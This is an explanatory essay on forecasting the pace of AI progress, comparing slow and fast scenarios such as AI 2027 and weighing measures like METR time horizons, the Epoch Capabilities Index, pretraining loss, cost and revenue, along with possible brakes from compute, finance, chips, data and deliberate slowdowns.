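# Slow and Fast Scenarios of AI Progress: What Counts as a Reasonable Pace

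## What slow and fast mean in forecasts of AI

AI forecasters try to estimate when AI systems will reach specified levels of ability and what will happen when they do. They use measured trends, surveys of researchers, mathematical models and judgement, and their estimates can differ by decades. Governments, companies and research funders have to assume some pace of progress when they write laws and budgets, and the choice is often presented to them as one between a slow scenario and a fast one. The best-known fast scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, AI takes over AI research and surpasses human ability within about two years.

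On 3 April 2025 the user Tenoke (2025) posted *AI 2027* to Hacker News, a discussion site. One reader, ikerino, thought the story began reasonably but soon turned into science fiction, and asked for a study of the opposite case, "the slowest reasonable pace of development we could expect".

A user called layer8 answered that the slowest pace is "a sudden and permanent plateau", where every attempt at further progress has drawbacks serious enough to make it unworkable. The logic is hard to fault, since only decline would be slower than no progress. But ikerino had asked for the slowest *reasonable* pace, and layer8 gave no probability for the plateau, so a planner cannot tell from the reply whether to prepare for it.

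In the other reply, ddp26 pointed to the research papers behind the scenario. These give ranges of dates, including the 10th percentile (the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival) and the 90th. In ddp26's view, the research fitted "a similar story unfolding over 8-10 years instead of 2".

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland's median, the date by which he gave it even odds of arriving, was 2030. Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028. The median for three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch was 2033, and FutureSearch later gave its own median as November 2033 in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*. Eight to ten years from April 2025 is therefore close to the middle of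 the FutureSearch forecast. The 90th percentiles were much later: 2040 for Jurkovic and beyond 2050 for Lifland and the FutureSearch forecasters. A superhuman coder is also only one step in the scenario, so the full scenario would take longer.

### Four meanings of "baseline"

A baseline is the default pace of progress in a plan or forecast. People use the word for at least four things.

One is the *slowest plausible pace*, which is what ikerino wanted. It is the least progress that still has more than a small probability, and that probability has to be stated. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance that a milestone arrives after 2050, then 2050 marks the slowest plausible pace at the 5% level. At the 10% level the date would be earlier, even though the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed.

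Another is the *central expectation*, usually the median. It gives a planner the middle of the forecast but not its spread.

*Trend continuation* is the assumption that a measured rate of progress carries on unchanged. Its forecasts depend heavily on which past period is measured, though it is often treated as neutral because it seems to require only arithmetic. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. In early 2025, according to Lifland and Jurkovic, the leading figure at 80% success was 15 minutes. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, takes a little over nine doublings. METR's data for 2019 to 2025 gave a doubling time of roughly seven months, and continuing that trend puts month-long tasks in the autumn of 2030. The limited data from 2024 onward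 gave three and a half months, and continuing that trend puts them at the end of 2027. Trend continuation is also not reliably a middle estimate. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd published figures for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026, and they proved too slow, as Todd (2026) reported in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

The last meaning is the *planning assumption*, the pace someone chooses to prepare for. The choice depends on both what is likely and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. For example, engineers build a flood wall for a flood they do not expect this year.

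People who accept the same forecast of AI progress can sound like sceptics and enthusiasts when the dates they give mean different things. Suppose four officials in a labour ministry are discussing when AI will be able to do most clerical work. All four accept a forecast that gives a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2032 and 95% by 2050. The first official says 2050, the slowest plausible pace if chances below 5% are ignored. The second says 2032, the median. The third says 2030, after extending a line on a chart. The fourth says 2028, because the retraining programme this official runs takes two years to set up and a 25% chance of needing it by then seems too high to leave it unprepared.

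### Scenarios, forecasts and percentiles

A scenario is a described course of events that people use to think through or test a plan, and it may or may not have a probability attached. A forecast assigns probabilities to outcomes. Adding details makes a scenario more vivid but less likely to come true as written. If a story contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the interviewer told Lifland, who helped write AI 2027, that however the world turns out, it will contain a number of specific things that looked improbable beforehand. Lifland broadly agreed and said that the team had tried to get the most important points right.

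A wrong detail is weak evidence against a scenario. It is more useful to ask how fast the scenario is compared with other plausible ones. When *AI 2027* came out, co-author Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it be read as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four in five of the futures he considered possible. Several members of the team had median forecasts later than the scenario's timeline.

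The single most likely year (the mode) can also differ from the median. AI forecasts nearly always have a long tail on the late side, because a milestone cannot arrive in the past but could be delayed by decades. This tail makes the median later without moving the mode. The philosopher Toby Ord, who argues for planning on a broad spread of dates, gives an example in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led work on *AI 2027*, had forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast's mode was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. No single year conveys that spread, and Ord remarks that most people take a named year as the point after which they can complain that nothing has happened.

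According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers compared the group's earlier modal forecast with the output of a new model run at median settings in the winter of 2025–26. Part of the "delay" they reported came from this change of statistic, but the group's forecasters had also moved their estimates later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035.

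Forecasts also rest on conditions that people often leave out when they repeat the dates. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no serious supply disruption and no slowdown imposed by governments or AI companies. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who thinks a deliberate slowdown is fairly likely can accept all of these conditional dates and still expect the milestones to come later.

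### Ability, use and what comes after

Capability is what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Adoption is how widely people use AI and how much they let it do on its own. Many forecasters expect one to advance quickly and the other slowly.

In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Alexander forecasts separately when AI will be able to do most knowledge work and when it will actually do much of it. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His single most likely scenario has this happening in 2031, so here too the mode falls before the median. He then estimates a "diffusion gap", the further time until AI really does half of those jobs, and gives a 50% chance that it will be shorter than ten years. The personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most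 jobs to being present in most of them, and AI has so far spread faster. AI might also shorten the gap by helping to install itself. Regulation could lengthen it, and this possibility accounts for most of the probability he gives to long gaps. Adding the median gap to the median date for capability suggests that AI will do half of knowledge work by around 2044, though this is only a rough figure because medians of skewed distributions do not add exactly. A software engineer looking at capability could therefore call his forecast fast, while a labour economist looking at employment could call it moderate.

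Alexander also estimates the "superhuman gap", the time from AI that can do most knowledge work to AI that is plainly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. His median is four years, less than half his median for diffusion. He therefore expects that AI will probably surpass the best human minds before ordinary offices have finished adopting human-level AI.

The date when a milestone arrives is separate from the speed of events after it, which forecasters call takeoff. A milestone can arrive late and still be followed by a takeoff of months if AI that can do research improves itself, or arrive early and be followed by decades of gradual change if computing power, experiments or institutions slow progress. The AI Futures Project considers takeoff at least as important to forecast as arrival, and notes that it gets far less attention. Regulators have more time to write rules if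 the milestone arrives late, and more time to correct them if takeoff is slow.

A "timeline" is a view of how long AI will take to reach a stated milestone, so the word misleads when nobody states the milestone. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists several milestones people mean, including AI with some particular ability, AI running AI research without humans, an effect in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These milestones may be years apart.

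### How "long" timelines became short

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have also changed. In an April 2025 essay, *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalled the debate before ChatGPT. People with short timelines thought extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, and that preparation should start immediately because it could take just as long. People with long timelines replied that nothing pointed to such systems in the next 30 years or so, and that attention should go to present problems such as bias and surveillance. Toner (2025) observed that the long-timelines camp had since moved to dates that the short-timelines camp once had to defend. According to Ord, many firm believers in long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

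To show how bold the early claim once was, Toner cites a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that spent 8,500 words defending a chance above 10% of advanced AI by 2036. In that post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put the chance at 1% or more.

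Karnofsky acknowledged that his evidence was thin. The best survey he could find implied a 10% chance of AI able to do most human jobs by 2024, using the median answer, or by 2034, using the mean. He distrusted it because the researchers had probably answered off the cuff and those who take part in such surveys may be unusually keen on the technology. He could infer little about AI's abilities from trends in computing power. He relied mostly on long conversations with three young researchers about which technical obstacles remained. One of them was Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, who by January 2025 was predicting AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026 or 2027.

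Individual forecasts have shortened in the same way. The AI Futures Project reconstructs Kokotajlo's median as roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2030 by late 2020. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2035 by mid-2024. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast fell from about 50 years away to about five within five years. One reader of Toner's essay objected that such changes reflect the opinions of people who follow AI closely. Two months earlier, the reader wrote, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they laughed and said "not in our lifetimes". The physicists may not have known the latest systems, and the forecasters may not know physics. Either way, a "long" timeline in 2016 meant the mid-2040s at the earliest, while Ord's example of a long timeline today is a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Readers therefore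 need to know when an older document was written to understand what it means by slow or conservative assumptions.

As of December 2026, AI is improving faster than its historical trend. METR estimated in November that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its past rate (possibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's help with the research accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave this as their main reason for bringing their dates forward. If there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%. One of their simpler calculations assumes that progress continues at its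 recent rate without speeding up further, and it also reaches a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, so a forecast that only extends the current trend can now be a fast one. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people have begun to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

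## Choosing what to measure

A forecast that extends a trend depends on what the forecaster measures, and in the second half of 2026 different measures showed very different rates of progress. OpenAI's new base models were improving at predicting text about seven times faster than its models had from 2022 to 2025. The price of achieving a given score on a science exam was falling about 13-fold a year. Yet the economist Jason Furman could find only small and doubtful gains in productivity. People who disagree about whether AI progress is slow or fast may therefore all be reading their figures correctly.

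### Time horizon

Many of the dated forecasts described above rely on METR's time horizon. METR gives skilled people a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The AI may finish a task of that length in minutes.

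The length of task an AI can handle depends heavily on the success rate required. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR estimated that it could handle tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, as the forum user tdko pointed out. Someone who needs the AI to succeed 80% of the time can therefore only give it tasks less than a fifth as long.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that, at 50% success, GPT-4 managed four-minute tasks in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks in February 2026. Task length had reached 17 hours by April, according to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*. That is eight doublings since GPT-4, or about one every four and a half months.

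Then the test stopped working for the strongest models. METR can measure a model only if some tasks are too hard for it, and Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had moved to a new task suite only in January. After the 17-hour result, it said that its methods could no longer give accurate figures. One Useful Thing mentions other studies that suggest 17 weeks or more, which is at least 40 times as long in working hours. Forecasters can still extrapolate the old trend, but they cannot check it against the models of late 2026.

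The tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, while a real assignment may depend on other people or change halfway through. In March 2026 METR asked software project maintainers to review code written by AI agents that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it, according to METR's *Notes*.

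OpenAI's internal figures support the same conclusion. According to its *Research acceleration*, in October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. On a METR test, these results would imply a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours, six months after METR's own figure had reached 17 hours. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's and vary widely. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code that serves models to users. Still, the comparison shows that a 17-hour horizon does not mean an AI can take over two days of someone's job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about both the level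 of ability and its growth. The case is weaker on growth, since the share of longer tasks that OpenAI's agents completed nearly tripled in seven months.

In July METR (2026) proposed a measure without a fixed ceiling, the "expenditure horizon". It is the budget below which an AI agent makes more progress on an open-ended problem than human experts would for the same money. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people had spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, by a very uncertain estimate, and that six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The two best models made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. Volunteers had already made the starting program more than 20 times faster, so the easy gains were gone.

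### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI deals with the problem of tests running out by combining many of them. Its Epoch Capabilities Index borrows a method from school examinations, where pupils who sat different papers still have to be ranked on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three together from the full set of scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

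The formula also shows why single benchmarks give such different impressions of pace. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, are equally difficult on Epoch's scale, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. When a model rises from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. By Epoch's figures, the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, or about four months of progress at that rate. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points also corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, 14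 points a year means a doubling every four months or so, close to what METR measured directly.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures rely on programming and mathematics, which are easy to train for because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures in April. Progress had sped up on the index, the time horizon and a combined mathematics score, with reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem before answering) improving two to three times faster than other models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, which indicates steady progress. WeirdML allows a model five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in training. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might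 have missed a change in pace.

The pace also depends on whose models one counts. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the index by company and finds that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. Someone who followed only Anthropic would date the acceleration a year later than someone who followed the leading model of the day.

A high score does not guarantee useful work either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. None met the standard it sets for employees, including the two at the top of the index. Epoch also uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with practice, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that they struggled to. The index averages over existing benchmarks, so it can rise steadily while models still lack a particular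 ability.

### The cost of a fixed score

Another approach is to hold the ability constant and track its price. Epoch's September 2026 report set the ability at a score of 81.25% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science, and tracked the price of having a model at that level answer one question. The price fell about 13-fold a year, or by nearly half every quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. DNA sequencing, the nearest comparison in the report, became cheaper about a quarter as fast.

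The 13-fold figure is an average, and the rate varies with the exam, score and period chosen. In Epoch's own example, the price per question fell from 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a rate of more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.23-fold on another. Estimates in Epoch's previous work ranged from 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance.

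Falling cost shows how quickly an ability spreads to people with less money. It does not show whether the best models are improving, because the price of last year's ability could keep falling for years after they stopped improving. Falling cost also does not mean that users spend less. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September.

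### Pretraining loss

The largest acceleration of 2026 appears in a measure that AI companies rarely publish. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and other methods then turn it into a useful assistant. Pretraining loss grades only the first stage. The developer shows the model text it has not seen before, notes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages over all N tokens:

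loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. These were measured on the company's own code, and lower is better. If they are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for the recent model.

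*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

That ratio is not a sevenfold acceleration in what AI can do. Loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out. Those were the years of the first reasoning models, whose gains came from the later stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, sets loss beside Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report, lists the figures for four OpenAI models:

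| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. A limit of 0.88 on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

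The cause of the 2026 break is also disputed. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-running research and investment in computing power, and less to AI's own contribution. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated ideas at once. If so, the steep line partly reflects catching up and should flatten. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape could be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. With less than a year of data after the break, nobody can yet tell whether it marks a new pace or a single jump.

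Comparing losses between companies is even harder, because companies test on different text and divide it into tokens differently. Microsoft could report a comparable loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it used OpenAI's test data and the same tokens. Some of any text is also unpredictable, so loss can't reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Near that minimum, loss would fall more slowly even if each small drop brought a larger gain in ability.

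### Revenue and output

Economic measures record what people do with AI and what they will pay for it. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times the figure of a year earlier, according to *Fortune*'s report on a securities filing. But quarter-over-quarter growth had slowed from about 144% to about 47%, so the same accounts can be used to show either explosive growth or a sharp slowdown. Revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score because customers have to pay. But a company's revenue also rises when it takes business from a competitor, and when the price of a task falls 13-fold, the company has to sell 13 times as many tasks to earn the same amount.

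National output has moved far less. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Furman estimated that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The investment is enormous, but most of it is spent on imports, which do not count towards American output. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Both figures reflect the building and financing of AI, and would be much the same if the finished data centers turned out to be useless. Gains from using AI should appear in productivity, the output from each hour of work, but Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large".

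*How fast is transformative AI approaching?* (Pethokoukis, 2026) describes a similar consensus among many economists at American banks, government institutions and think tanks: AI is an important technology, but there is no strong evidence of a break with history. The output figures are good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but much weaker evidence of what the newest models can do. Firms take years to reorganise around a new tool, and a model released in November cannot have affected that summer's output.

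### Which measure for which purpose

The right measure depends on what would cause the harm or the cost that a policy is meant to deal with.

| Purpose | Measures to use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security rules | The Epoch Capabilities Index and direct tests of dangerous abilities, with pretraining loss as an early sign; then the cost of a fixed score | One attacker can misuse an ability that hardly any business has adopted, so the rules have to keep up with the strongest models. Loss helps to predict a model's strength before its later training but misses what that training adds. Cost shows when people with small budgets will have the same ability. |
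| Labour policy | Success on real work at 80% or more, the cost of that work compared with wages, and adoption | Employers reassign work when AI does it reliably and cheaply enough. Tests with tidy tasks and a 50% pass mark suggest that this will happen sooner than it does. |
| Public finance | Revenue, GDP and productivity, with capability measures as a warning for later years | Taxes fall on wages, profits and spending, which change only when people use AI or invest in it. A budget based on benchmark scores could count on income that arrives years late. |

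## Setting a slowest plausible pace

A planner who has chosen a measure still has to decide how slowly it could plausibly rise. The planner could assume AI stops improving today, take a late date from someone's forecast, set every cause of progress to its slowest defensible value, or use the slowest stretch in the past record. The results can differ by decades, and only the forecast comes with a probability.

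### Four definitions

*No further progress* is the permanent plateau that layer8 proposed in reply to ikerino. It is easy to test a plan against because today's models are available to examine. But it has no probability attached, and the measurements cannot supply one. A quantity that will eventually level off grows almost exponentially at first, so a forecaster would have to guess the ceiling from the early part of the curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting such a curve, since METR has seen no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling wildly. People have also announced a plateau too early. In April 2025, in the same discussion, the user 9dev wrote that AI already needed exponentially more computing power for negligible gains. Models could then handle tasks of about 15 minutes at 80% success.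 About a year later, by Naam's figures, they could handle tasks of four hours.

*A low percentile of a forecast* (or a high one, such as the 95th, if the forecast is of dates) allows for causes that nobody thought to list. But the tail is the least reliable part of a forecast. Checking whether someone's 5% chances come true one time in 20 takes dozens of settled forecasts, and nobody has dozens of transformative technologies to practise on. The conditions that Lifland and Jurkovic set also exclude some of the most likely causes of a long delay, so even their 90th percentiles may be too early for a planner who has to allow for everything.

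Setting every cause at its slowest defensible value lets specialists check each figure. An engineer can dispute the figure for chips, and a banker the figure for investment. But the combination can be far less likely than any one of its parts. If three slow values are independent and each has a 10% chance, the chance that all three occur is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. A planner who treats the combination as a one-in-ten case overstates its probability by a factor of 100.

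However, brakes on AI are not independent. In an investment crash, AI companies would order fewer chips, chipmakers would postpone new factories, and developers would pay fewer experts to write training material. Suppose a crash has a 10% chance of happening and would give each of three brakes a 60% chance. If each brake has a 10% chance overall, its chance without a crash must be about 4.4%. The chance of all three is then 0.1 × 0.6³ + 0.9 × 0.044³, or about 2.2%, more than 20 times the 0.1% chance if they were independent.

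But a single brake may be enough to slow progress. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With the crash in the example, it falls to 21% because the brakes tend to occur together. A planner should therefore worry more about one serious obstacle than about everything going slowly at once.

*The slowest stretch in the past record* has the advantage that it actually happened, so it reflects how all the causes interact. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. On these figures, the slowest pace on record is a doubling about every seven months. But the record is short, and computing power grew exponentially throughout it, so it doesn't show what happens when that growth slows. A record going back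 to the 1970s would include the "AI winters", when funders lost interest, but nobody has time horizons for those years.

The low percentile is the best of the four for planning, because a planner can weigh it against the consequences of being wrong. The other three are useful as checks on it. For example, if a forecaster's 5% case still has task length doubling every seven months, the forecaster needs to justify being 95% sure that AI will at least match its slowest pace since 2019, even if computing power no longer grows as fast as it has.

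### What could slow progress

METR had an unusual chance to look for obstacles to AI progress in the autumn of 2026, when its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. They saw no evidence of an obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR added that its understanding had changed several times during the work and that it was not confident. Outsiders can hardly check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained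 that the report "is missing too much". Even if the finding is correct, it covers only one company until late 2027, and some obstacles would probably take effect later than that.

Slower growth in *computing power* is the brake that researchers have worked out most fully. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the observation that time horizons and computing power both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model a developer can improve its AI by training with more computing power or by finding better algorithms. But finding algorithms takes experiments, and experiments also need computing power. Both routes therefore depend on the same input, and the model reduces to a short rule:

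future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. Time horizon rose roughly as predicted across about a 10,000-fold range of training compute, with some flattening at the top. They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend continued. They would reach 80% success seven years later than on trend, because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown.

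Those dates are already outdated. Starting from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026, even a 14-month doubling time would reach month-long tasks at 50% success in mid-2030. The rule also assumes that computing power, not research labour, limits the search for algorithms, an assumption that Whitfill and colleagues call contestable. This rules out AI that improves its own software fast enough to outpace the supply of hardware. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. That is evidence against the rule but does not refute it, since experiments use computing power too. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right,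 a slowdown in compute growth would still slow AI progress.

Part of the recent pace may also come from a one-time shift of computing power to reinforcement learning. Early in 2026 the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing power. Without buying more chips, a company that devotes 1% of its computing power to reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold, but one that devotes half can only double it. By October METR had seen no such slowdown, at least at Anthropic.

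*Finance* determines how much computing power companies can buy. Capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of scenarios for British policymakers. Spending that doubles every two years rises 32-fold in a decade, and no industry of this size can keep that up for long. OpenAI's own forecast already had growth slowing, so finance can slow progress without a crash. As of late 2026 investors were still eager, and Anthropic had just had a very successful stock market debut. Even after a crash, much of what companies had built would remain. In the discussion that ikerino started, the user photonthug pointed out that investments that disappoint still pay for computers and power supplies, which someone will then find a use for.

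*Chip supply* can slow the growth of computing power even if spending doesn't fall. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the computing power each dollar buys will keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, but a shortage could stop that growth. Most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a blockade or war there would cut supply and could well set off the investment crash too. A calculation should therefore not treat finance and chip supply as independent risks.

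*Data* could run short because developers have already used much of the good public text. The Llama 3.1 models give some idea of what a shortage would look like. Meta trained them all on the same body of text, though they ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The gain from extra computing power shrank for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for the imbalance between model size and data, their straight line fitted better. A shortage might therefore increase the computing power needed for each improvement without ending improvement. For now, the 2026 evidence points against a shortage. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since February than in the years before, which would be unlikely if the company were about to run out of useful text.

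*Current architectures* may have limits that more data and computing power cannot overcome. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to METR's 2026 results, argues that unreliability is still the main problem with generative AI and that a graph based on 50% success does not address it. He thinks much of the recent progress probably came from adding conventional tools, such as programs that run and verify code, and not from larger models. Tools do matter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, using the test's neutral software and 99.9% using special software. But pretraining loss, which measures a model without any tools, has also improved sharply. Marcus's argument is a reason to suspect that gains from tools may run out, but it is weaker as evidence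 that they already have.

Progress may also be slow on *tasks whose results are hard to check*. Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise success, and it may take years to learn whether a new research direction was worthwhile. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Yet METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". So far, the difficulty of checking results has delayed progress on these tasks but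 not stopped it. This matters especially for the AI research speed-up, because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research and is very hard to grade.

### Slowing down on purpose

AI progress could also slow because the companies choose to stop or because others stop them. Zvi Mowshowitz lists this possibility separately from bottlenecks in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, Amodei published a second essay around the start of December, describing what legislation should contain and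 what Anthropic has already done on its own.

None of this had visibly slowed progress by December. OpenAI replaced the abandoned model with GPT-6.2 Astra within months. Cancelling a release also slows the public's access more than it slows the company's own research. Anthropic's acceleration, for example, rests partly on models that it had not released.

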